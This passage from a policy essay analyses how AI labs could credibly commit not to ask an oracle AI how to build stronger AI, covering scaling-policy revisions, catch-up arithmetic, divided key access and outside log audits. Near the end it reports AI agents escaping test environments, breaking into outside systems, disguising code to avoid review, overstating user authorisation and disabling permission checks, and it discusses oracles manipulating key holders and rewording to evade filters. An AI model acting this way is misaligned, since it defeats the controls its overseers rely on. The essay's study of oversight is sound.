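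The notice a company gives before changing a rule also matters. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to publishing changes before they took effect. Version 3.0 allows it to publish them on the same day. Short notice hardly matters for a rule about training runs, because a large run takes months. But staff could save up capability questions and ask them all within hours of a repeal. A ban on asking therefore needs a notice period that is long enough for rivals to respond and hard to shorten.

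A contract is stronger than an internal rule if the company picks a partner with little reason to waive it. An investor who would profit from a faster race will probably agree to waive it when asked. A partner that would lose from the race, such as a safety charity entitled to a large payment after a breach, has less reason to agree.

Even when a law requires a company to follow its own rule, the company may still be free to change it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law penalises developers for breaking their framework but lets them change it, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

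A company that wants a stricter law can lobby for one. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, accuses technology companies of asking for one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require.

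### How long a lead lasts

A leading laboratory may be able to stop asking an oracle AI how to build stronger AI for a time without losing its lead, even if its rival goes on asking. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan calculates how long that time is. The paper models a leading and a following country, but the arithmetic is the same for two laboratories.

The follower closes the capability gap G in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount, a, each month. Diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge to the follower, closes a fixed fraction, δ, of whatever gap is left. If the leader stops, the gap therefore shrinks at a rate of a + δG, and the follower draws level after

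catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a

Here G is the gap at the moment the leader stops, and u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at that moment.

Suppose the follower is six months behind, meaning it would need six months at its present speed to reach the leader's present position. If δ is 13.3% a month and u is 3.9, the catch-up time is 12 months, because the follower slows down as less remains to copy. After six months it still has 31% of the gap to close, which takes another six months.

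The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption of the model, not a result. The AI Futures Project suggested a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12, and Gan chose the rate of diffusion to match. In the full version of the model, where research speeds up over time, this requires diffusion to supply 81% of the follower's progress at the start, but nobody has measured the real share.

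The answer changes a lot if the follower copies less. With the same six-month lag, Gan finds that the follower catches up in 7.6 months when diffusion supplies 41% of its initial progress, and in 6.0 months when diffusion supplies none. A follower that copies nothing but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. A rival that freely asks a good oracle is probably closer to these cases than to the first one.

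Amodei has described the limit in similar terms. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes him as writing that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" that US companies have over authoritarian regimes. If he means the lead in months, Gan's main case allows a slowdown about twice that long, but less against a rival with equal computing power.

Better security is one way for a leader to gain time without anyone else's agreement. When Gan halves the rate of diffusion, the longest pause that preserves the lead grows from 12.0 to 15.2 months. For an oracle's owner, better security means guarding the answers it already has, since a rival that steals them can advance without asking an oracle anything.

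### How far a leader can slow down

A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it advances at speed ν, the gap moves towards

(ν − a)/δ

and the overtaking threshold is ν = a. A leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research never loses its lead, because diffusion dries up as the follower draws level. Below that speed the follower eventually passes, unless the leader reaches the end of the race first.

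In the example above, the follower's own research accounts for about a fifth of its speed, so the leader could slow to a fifth of its former pace without being passed. The full model gives a lower limit of 13%, which is the speed of the follower's own research relative to the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. Since quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its pace, the leader can cut the share of its computing power used for capability research from 50% to about 0.86%. At 0.5%, the follower passes it after about 20 months. At 0.06%, the share that would be best for a group of laboratories with no outside rival, a foreign follower passes after about 13.6 months.

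A leader near the threshold stays ahead, but its lead shrinks almost to nothing, and one good answer from the follower's oracle could close the remaining gap.

Gan's equations also give a rough estimate for a leader that refuses to ask. If it keeps half its computing power on capability research but never uses a model better than its first one to help, it needs about 30 months to reach the end instead of 18, as calculated earlier. In the main case it still finishes first, with the follower about three quarters of the way there. But if the follower makes all its progress without copying, it repeats the leader's full-speed path six months late and passes the restrained leader at around month 21. Whether a laboratory can refuse alone and still finish first therefore depends mostly on how much of its rival's progress comes from copying.

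### Rules that make the leader safer and the world less safe

A leader that holds back may not reduce the danger even if it keeps its lead, because the follower can cause a catastrophe too. Gan tests the pacing rules from the previous section on a leader whose follower races throughout. The table gives the percentage risk that either causes a catastrophe. In the middle column, the danger ends for both when one finishes the race, while in the last column it continues until both have finished.

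| Leader's rule | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both must finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 99 |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29 | 94 |
| Compute floors (5% capability, 25% safety) | 41 | 86 |
| Safety floor | 57 | 99 |
| 12-month pause, all for customers | 71 | 96 |
| Research-model lag | 87 | 97 |
| Risk ceiling | 97 | 99 |

The research-model lag slightly lowers the risk from the leader's own AI but raises the combined risk from 80% to 87%. It slows the leader mainly near the end, when its models are most dangerous, and this gives the follower time to narrow the gap. Two very capable programmes then run at the same time, and the follower's contribution to the risk rises from 13 to 36 percentage points. The risk ceiling fails for the same reason. Compute floors do better because they spread the delay over the whole period and allow much more safety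 research.

This result depends heavily on the middle column's assumption that the winner can make the loser's AI safe, for example by a defensive intervention. If the winner can't, the lag no longer raises the risk, but no rule in the table then brings the risk below 86%. Still, a laboratory that adopts a lag alone should at least move computing power into safety research at the same time, and early.

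### What Anthropic promised before and after February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the best-documented case of a company revising a costly promise because of its rivals. Under version 2.2 (2025), if a model in training became as capable as one that required stronger protection against theft, Anthropic would pause the training until that protection was in place. It would also delete any existing model that it couldn't protect adequately, even with temporary measures. The company expected to need such steps only rarely.

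Under a footnote to the section on policy changes, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Its reasoning was that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, it would also admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moved this reasoning from a footnote to the introduction. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful companies would decide how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations on its own.

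An appendix sets out what it will do in three situations:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed to contain the risk, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match them, and will delay development until it can.
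- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

The list omits the most dangerous situation, in which a careless rival is level or ahead. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the latest of these versions, says that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This does not oblige the company to pause, and it was already free to do so.

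Anthropic's second reason for the rewrite, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, was that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a serious problem for any ban that starts at a threshold. The more restrictive the ban, the stronger the temptation to judge that a model is below the threshold, and the assessments leave plenty of room for judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling out that level of capability required more subjective assessments than it would like.

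The definition of "highly capable" has also changed. In version 3.0 it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 excluded the case where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic describes the threshold as having "proven difficult to operationalize". These changes may all be honest clarifications, but the one in version 3.4 also makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic made it four months before announcing in its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold.

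That announcement seems to make the appendix apply. But the first promise, to delay, requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, and OpenAI claims strong progress towards its own automated researcher. So that promise probably doesn't apply now, when AI is taking over AI research.

Versions 2.2 and 3.0 both govern the protections a company must have in place. Neither forbids asking a model how to build a better one, so a company that met every requirement could ask as many such questions as it liked.

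### Whether an escape clause weakens a promise

People who read the earlier policy as an unconditional promise had good reason to see version 3.0 as a retreat. But a conditional promise can be more useful. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if a laboratory promises never to ask and its rival believes it, the rival gets 1.44 by asking and 1.35 by refraining, so it asks. If the laboratory instead promises to refrain for as long as its rival does, and can see and respond to a breach at once, the rival gets only 1.05 by asking, because both will ask, so it refrains.

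The conditional promise is also easier to believe, because a laboratory that has promised to start asking if its rival does will want to keep that promise. Once the rival has started, a laboratory that has promised never to ask gets 0.96 if it keeps its promise and 1.05 if it breaks it. The rival knows this and may expect it to break its promise.

The effect of an escape clause depends on what triggers it. If the trigger is a breach by the rival, the rival has a reason to refrain. Anthropic's old footnote had a looser trigger, because it also covered a competitor "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. A forecast would have been enough, and laboratories can be as wrong about each other as the United States was about Soviet missiles. The justification was loose too, because three laboratories that each contribute a third of the danger can each argue that their own part makes little difference,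 and all three can relax their commitments at once.

The lead clause in version 3.0 gives the follower no reason to hold back, because the follower can end the leader's pause by racing to catch up. The clause gives the leader time for safety work, which may be worth having, but it can't produce joint restraint. It would also be easier to check if the company replaced "significant lead" with a number, for example by promising to stay paused until the follower's estimated catch-up time falls to three months.

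The second promise in the appendix is much closer to the conditional promise that works, because Anthropic's restraint depends on restraint by others. But its condition is hard to meet, because all competitors must provide strong evidence of safety. If each of four competitors independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all four do is only 41%. One secretive company is enough to suspend the promise for everyone. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself, and acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

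A good escape clause for an oracle owner would require evidence that a rival has asked an oracle how to build stronger AI, let the owner ask no more than the rival has, and restore the ban when the rival stops. Such evidence is hard to get because one laboratory can't normally see another's questions. Without outside inspectors, the owner will either never invoke the clause or do so on suspicion.

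### OpenAI's promise to give way

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter is a statement of principles, not the legal document that set up the company.

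A promise to assist binds the laboratory that has fallen behind, whereas most promises of restraint bind the leader. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues, a leader ahead by 0.2 could keep its safety level at only 0.4 because its rival's enmity was 0.5. If a believable promise to assist lowered that enmity to 0.2, the leader could be completely safe. A laggard that doesn't mind losing has no reason to ask its oracle how to catch up, so the leader has no reason to keep asking either.

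The promise is very hard to rely on in practice, because OpenAI decides which projects share its values and how close they are to success. It also left the details to case-by-case agreements. Every laboratory has an interest in concluding that its rivals' values fall short. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace and wrote that "we need to pace the frontier", but he didn't offer to stop competing.

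Like Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed Amodei's essay within nine hours of its publication, according to Berkowitz. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, saying that if they didn't, people would know the statements were a bid for favourable regulation. Sacks was not neutral, since he also argues that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. But he had a point, because none of the four lost anything by agreeing.

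### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work in 2026 after their own systems misbehaved. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Axios reports that the company then paused parts of its frontier development. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time.

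Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

The widest pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI stopped the training run involved and announced a pause in all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and in any use of them with tools. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

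These episodes are good evidence that a laboratory can choose to stop valuable work within weeks, without a law requiring it, but weak evidence about whether it would keep a commitment not to ask an oracle AI how to build stronger AI. The companies chose the scope and end of each pause themselves, and they were repairing faults that also threatened their own business. OpenAI didn't visibly lose its position because of the August pause either, since a new flagship model followed within a week. None of the three pauses involved a laboratory staying stopped while a rival used the time to overtake it, which would be a harder test.

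They also covered the wrong activity. Pausing a training run leaves researchers free to ask existing models for better training methods. Even OpenAI's September pause, which did restrict the use of its models, applied only to use with tools. A pure oracle has no tools, so its owner could have kept asking it capability questions during the pause.

Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research is a better example of restraint, because it restricts when the company can ask the model for help and is meant as a standing rule. But two weeks is a small part of a six-month lead, so a rival's progress will give Anthropic little reason to drop the rule.

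### The hydrogen bomb decision

The United States once considered giving up a decisive technology on its own, and chose not to. After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. In October the committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against it. Six of the eight members present wanted the country never to build the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other nations to join a pledge not to proceed.

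Fermi and Rabi thought that such a pledge could work even without inspections. A rival would have to test a hydrogen bomb before relying on it, other countries could probably detect the test, and the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate. A good conditional promise should make breaches detectable and have a response ready, as theirs did. Oracle owners have no equivalent of the test, since even the closest event, the training run that uses the oracle's answers, happens after the rival has obtained them.

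The commissioners opposed the bomb by three to two, but neither they nor their advisers could bind the president. On 31 January 1950 Harry Truman announced that work on it would continue. By one participant's account, he asked only whether the Russians could do it, and when his advisers said yes, he replied that there was no choice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the same reason in September 2026, Axios reports, saying that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

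The Soviet Union had been working on a hydrogen bomb since before the committee met, so American restraint alone might not have prevented a Soviet bomb. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and a full one in 1955. Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on the American programme, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have followed the committee's advice at little risk, because its large stock of atomic bombs would have protected it while it caught up. He thought Truman should have asked how long the United States would have had to respond if the Soviet Union built one first.

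## Dividing access to the oracle

A rule against capability questions can fail because the leaders repeal it or because an employee breaks it. Dividing access mainly addresses violations by employees. The owner divides the work so that no single person can both ask the oracle a capability question and use the answer, much as a bank may require two people to open its vault.

### Ways to separate asking from using

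The owner can lock the channel that carries questions and give parts of the key to several people. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. To require two holders, the owner draws a straight line on a graph, uses the height where the line crosses the vertical axis as the key, and gives each holder a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, while a single point fits every possible key. To require three holders, the owner uses a parabola. The key should open the channel for only one question. Otherwise, anyone who has assembled it once can keep asking questions.

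Key holders may know little about AI research, so a review board can first judge whether the commitment allows a question. The board should also read project plans to catch forbidden questions that somebody has split into smaller ones.

The owner can also reserve the newest oracle for safety researchers and keep them apart from the engineers who train new models. A question about interpretability is then less dangerous, because the people who read the answer don't run the training. Separate teams would also make an exemption like the one in Anthropic's 14-day wait easier to check, since an inspector could look at who used the new model instead of judging which work counts as safety. But people change teams and talk to each other, and a safety method does little good until somebody applies it to the models the engineers are building.

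Developers can train a version of the oracle to decline capability questions, or have an automatic filter check each request. Either method screens a request in seconds and can cover the smaller problems that a model generates during research, which no human approver would see. But both methods will make mistakes, and a determined user can keep rewording a question until it gets through.

Finally, the owner can release answers only to those who need them. Someone who wants to know whether a model deceives its users may need only the verdict, so the owner can restrict the method behind it to a few people. This limits how far an answer spreads, though those who read it still can't forget it.

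### One question's route

Suppose a safety researcher at a laboratory that uses all these arrangements wants to ask the oracle for a better interpretability method. The delays and pass rates below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Who can stop the question | Working days | Legitimate questions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher submits the question, its purpose and a list of readers | Head of the safety team | 1 | 95% |
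| The board estimates how much the answer could speed up training | Review board | 5 | 80% |
| Two of three key holders unlock the oracle for this question | Any two key holders | 1 | 95% |
| The oracle answers or declines | The oracle | 0 | 90% |
| A reader from neither team checks the answer | The reader | 3 | 90% |

The board might narrow the question, for example to methods that work only on finished models. The final reader might remove a passage about which data are useless for training, then send the rest to four named safety researchers.

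The whole process takes ten working days. Although each step lets most legitimate questions through, only 58% get through all five. The delays also add up, because researchers often need the answer to one question before they can ask the next. Ten such questions would take 20 weeks, whereas a researcher with free access might ask them all in an afternoon.

The board could approve a whole project instead of each question, then audit a sample of the questions later. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends a similar method for catching an oracle that lies, by testing some of its answers, chosen only after it has given them. A laboratory could likewise choose which questions to audit after they have been asked, so that researchers never know in advance which ones will be checked. But the audit would come too late to stop anyone from reading an answer.

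### How many approvals to require

Suppose each approver has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a forbidden question and a 90% chance of passing a permitted one, independently of the others. If p is the chance that one approver agrees, the chance that at least k of n agree is

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i approvers from n. For two of three and a forbidden question, this is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%.

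| Approvals required | Forbidden question passes | Permitted question passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 72.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 91.9% |

Requiring approval from four of five people stops more forbidden questions than requiring it from three of three, and blocks fewer other questions. A designer who wants both benefits should therefore add approvers and allow one to dissent.

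But approvers who share an employer are unlikely to be independent. Suppose half the time all five follow the same senior colleague, and so act like one person with a 20% chance of error. The probability that a forbidden question gets its four approvals is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.0067, or 10.3%, about fifteen times as high as before.

Pressure from a chief executive who wants the forbidden question asked is worse. If it makes each approver 90% likely to agree, the last column of the table applies to that question too, and it passes almost 92% of the time.

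If a question needs approval from four of five keyholders, giving one key to an outsider does not give that outsider a veto, because the four insiders can still approve the question by themselves. If the outsider has only a 20% chance of agreeing, the question passes 71% of the time. Requiring the outsider's consent and that of three of the four insiders lowers the figure to 19%. In general, when k of n keyholders must approve, outsiders have a veto only if they hold more than n − k keys, which means at least two under a four-of-five rule.

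An untrustworthy oracle could also get the key holders to agree with one another. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that such an oracle could exploit rivalries and institutional weaknesses among the people around it, and an argument that persuades one key holder may persuade them all. Key holders should therefore read the questions but never talk to the oracle.

### Whom divided access binds

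Divided access holds employees to the organisation's rule, but the leaders who wrote the rule can get around it unless someone outside the organisation holds a key they need. Leaders appoint the review board, can replace a key holder who refuses, and can order engineers to remove the lock.

A laboratory's leaders may not even need to remove the oracle's safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards that the company uses in testing. If a laboratory keeps such a version of its oracle, its leaders can ask that version capability questions. A key held by an outsider has a similar weakness, because it protects only the locked copy. A laboratory that can run its oracle on other hardware, or train a similar one, does not need the outsider's consent. The outsider would therefore also need a way to check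 for other copies, perhaps with help from outsiders who hold the oracle's logs.

AI systems that do research may get round the controls as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a case in which Claude tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic found that the later Mythos 5.1, in rare cases, worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few other cases, it launched helper agents with permission checks turned off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. Mythos 5.1 is also somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. Approval for a capability question should therefore come through the lock itself, and never as a sentence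 in the request.

Dividing access to the oracle within the laboratory gives rivals useful evidence that one ambitious researcher can't break the promise alone. It is much weaker evidence that the leadership won't break it, because the leadership still has the same reasons to race. But it can make a breach harder to hide if a leader who wants an answer has to involve many other people.

### Secrecy in the Manhattan Project

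The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, divided knowledge on a large scale. According to the Nuclear Museum, the project told workers only what they needed to know and forbade them to discuss their jobs with anyone except designated supervisors. Travel between sites required permission from General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that many workers learned what they had been working on only when they heard about the Hiroshima bombing on the radio. A large organisation can evidently keep the parts of a dangerous technology separate for years.

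None of this restrained Groves. He was the only person who knew the entire project, and he controlled its pace, priorities and direction. According to Atomic Archive, an overwhelming advantage of secrecy was that the project could make decisions with little regard for normal peacetime politics, so long as the White House supported Groves. A commitment not to ask an oracle how to build stronger AI needs to limit that freedom, because its purpose is to slow down the people in charge.

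The scientists resisted the secrecy. Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, over the objections of Groves and other military leaders. Ben Diven, who worked there, recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that the colloquium was open to every staff member, hundreds of people, and that Oppenheimer insisted they could discuss everything. This openness also carried a risk, since Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed information about the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

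Secrecy between sites could also be dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in his talk *Los Alamos From Below* that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant handled uranium solutions without knowing that these could start a nuclear reaction, until Los Alamos sent people to explain. A safety team that can't see what the capability team is building may similarly miss a danger.

### Criticism and power inside the laboratory

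Employees can't object to work they don't know about. Suppose twelve people know that their laboratory has asked a forbidden question, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 46%. If strict secrecy reduces the twelve to three, the chance falls to 14%. Restricting who knows about a question therefore makes a breach harder to discover, whereas requiring many approvals has the opposite effect. The owner can get most of the benefit of both policies by letting all staff see the list of questions but restricting access to the answers. The list would reveal something about the laboratory's research plans, but much less than the answers would.

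Dividing access to the oracle can also concentrate power in the few people who can still use it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that an oracle could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that the design offers little protection against an operator who uses it foolishly. Requiring several operators to agree reduces both dangers, but giving a small inner circle free use of the oracle may increase the danger that its members gain such an advantage.

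*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that senior officials in an AI project or a government could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, then use them to build up power until they could stage a coup. The paper recommends that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders.

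A designer can largely reconcile that last recommendation with dividing access by letting many people use the oracle for ordinary work and requiring many people to consent to any capability question. Nobody should have a private channel, so the chief executive's questions would go through the same board and onto the same list as everyone else's. If leaders exempt themselves for reasons of security or speed, the commitment gives the most powerful people in the laboratory even more power.

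### The tiered releases of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, according to its system card. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had filters against dangerous uses in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards removed, and only vetted partners could use it, beginning with organisations that defend critical software. The September release, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, kept this structure, with a verification programme for life scientists and a separate one planned soon for cybersecurity specialists.

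The filters also hinder legitimate users. Anthropic admits that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development, because the filters pass many such requests to a less capable model.

These restrictions concern cybersecurity and biology, but Anthropic also restricts help with AI research. Fable 5's filters cover what the company calls frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. In the company's own applications, a weaker Claude model answers these requests, and the user sees which one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the filters also check files, search results and stored memory, so a user can't avoid them simply by putting the question in an attachment.

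In the original version, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, and the user would not be told. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes this first description from Anthropic in a post of 10 June. The company expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. After an outcry from researchers, it apologised and made the restriction visible. Fortune (2026) reported the change two days after the release.

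Visible refusals are also better than deliberately weakened answers for a laboratory's own oracle. A safety researcher who gets a weakened answer may take it for the oracle's best and rely on it, whereas one who gets a refusal can go to the review board. But a dishonest asker who gets a refusal knows to try other words. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that the company charges for refused requests of this kind, to discourage large-scale attempts to get round the filters. A laboratory could instead count the refusals each employee receives and investigate anyone with an unusual number.

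The restriction, which was still in force in November, applies to Anthropic's customers but not to its own research. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release. The June system card justifies the restriction on safety grounds, because the model might help other developers build equally risky systems without matching safeguards. The only reason in the developer documentation is commercial, since Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

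A restriction on customers could still help a leading developer stop asking its own oracle how to build stronger AI, because its lead would last longer if rivals couldn't ask that oracle either. But if the developer keeps asking, the restriction only protects its lead.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse in a post that Fortune quotes. He argued that the lab with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access to it. He claimed, "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance."

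Howard's rule would bind the leader, which Anthropic's filters don't do. But his conclusion doesn't follow, because a rival could advance the frontier by using the best model to train a better one. The rival would then have to stop, and the former leader could use the new model to overtake it. To prevent this, the rule would also have to forbid every other laboratory from using the best model to build a stronger one.

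## Letting outsiders check

A rival can't see what a laboratory asks its oracle, so it will only rely on the laboratory's promise not to ask how to build stronger AI if someone outside the laboratory can check the records and report a breach while there is still time to respond.

### What a monitor has to see

| Record | What a monitor can learn | What a monitor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Question log | Whether anyone asked a capability question | Questions put to an unlogged copy of the oracle |
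| Model that answered | Whether the laboratory used its newest oracle or an older one | Answers copied from a newer model |
| Use of computing power | Whether the logs account for all the hardware | Small amounts of unrecorded use |
| Later research | Whether experiments and training runs used the oracle's answers | Answers that nobody has used yet |

A monitor needs all of these records because one can reveal a gap in another. Suppose engineers suddenly halve the computing power they need for training. The monitor can ask for the notes and failed experiments behind the improvement. If there are none, and the question log shows no related questions, somebody may have used an unlogged copy of the oracle. That would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove a breach, since people sometimes have good ideas without writing much down.

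The log also has to include the questions that models generate for themselves and each other during research, not only those that people type.

Surveys about how people use a model are a poor substitute for logs of that use. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

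Measuring how fast a laboratory progresses is too imprecise to replace logs either. METR estimated that Anthropic's test scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on a little-known site, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR had inside data and a year of progress to work with. A rival with less data and a shorter period to study couldn't tell whether a laboratory had asked its oracle a few capability questions last month.

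### Why questions are harder to check than training runs

Suppose inspectors can account for the work of 99% of a laboratory's 100,000 chips. The other 1,000 might be idle, or the laboratory might be hiding what they do. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, the training threshold in the EU's AI Act. But grouped into servers of eight, each producing 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, they could write about a million 10,000-token answers in a day. These round numbers are only illustrative, but they show that too few hidden chips for a frontier training run can easily be enough to answer all the capability questions a research team could use.

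A training run also produces a model that outsiders can test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while the company is still using it internally. Testing helps even less with checking what developers asked an oracle, because an inspector can't work that out from the behaviour of the model they built.

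The logs may also be too long for outside evaluators to read. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell says of a team of outside evaluators at Anthropic in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Six evaluators who each read 200 entries a day would get through 24,000 in 20 working days. That is at most 0.0024% of the billion-plus agent decisions that Anthropic analysed in August. If the 24,000 entries were chosen at random from a log of that size, they would have a 91% chance of including a forbidden question if one entry in 10,000 contained one, but only about a 0.02% chance if there were ten in the whole log. Evaluators therefore need software that picks out suspicious entries for them to read.

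### What technical checks can do

Cryptography can stop a laboratory from secretly rewriting its log. Software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of every entry, then combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left. The laboratory gives this last fingerprint to the inspector every day. If the laboratory later changes or deletes an entry, the log's fingerprint will no longer match the inspector's copy. To prove that a particular entry belongs to a log of a billion, the laboratory needs to supply only about 30 fingerprints, less than a kilobyte, and can keep the other entries private. But this method can't detect a question that the laboratory never logged.

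An inspector can check which model gave a logged answer by running the question again on the model named in the log. An exact comparison is unreliable because different chips round numbers slightly differently. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) solves this by storing a compact record of the model's internal calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In tests, this method detected every substituted model and altered prompt, with no false alarms. A similar check could help enforce a research-model lag by showing that the newest oracle wrote an answer attributed to an older one. However, the inspector needs access to the models, and the tests used openly available models much smaller than a frontier laboratory's.

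Some server chips can also sign a statement identifying the software they are running, a feature called remote attestation. The signature can be trusted only if the chip's key stays secret. In October 2025 the TEE.fail attack showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract such keys. A laboratory has physical access to its own servers, so an inspector would also have to guard against tampering. A valid signature from one server also gives no evidence about what other servers are doing.

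*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concludes that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI work in six largely independent ways. Three rely on security features in the chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined opponent. The paper also covers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips, while a few servers are enough to answer questions. Designers of a ban on capability questions should therefore expect more from the people-based methods, because several employees may know about a question that no device recorded.

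By 2026 laboratories could sort their logs automatically, with software like the filters Anthropic applies to its customers' requests. An inspector would need to know how often such software fails. METR's *Featured Research* lists a March 2026 project in which METR tried to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Those systems look for misbehaving AI, but an inspector could test a question filter in a similar way, by planting capability questions in the log and counting how many the filter catches.

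### How late a discovery can be

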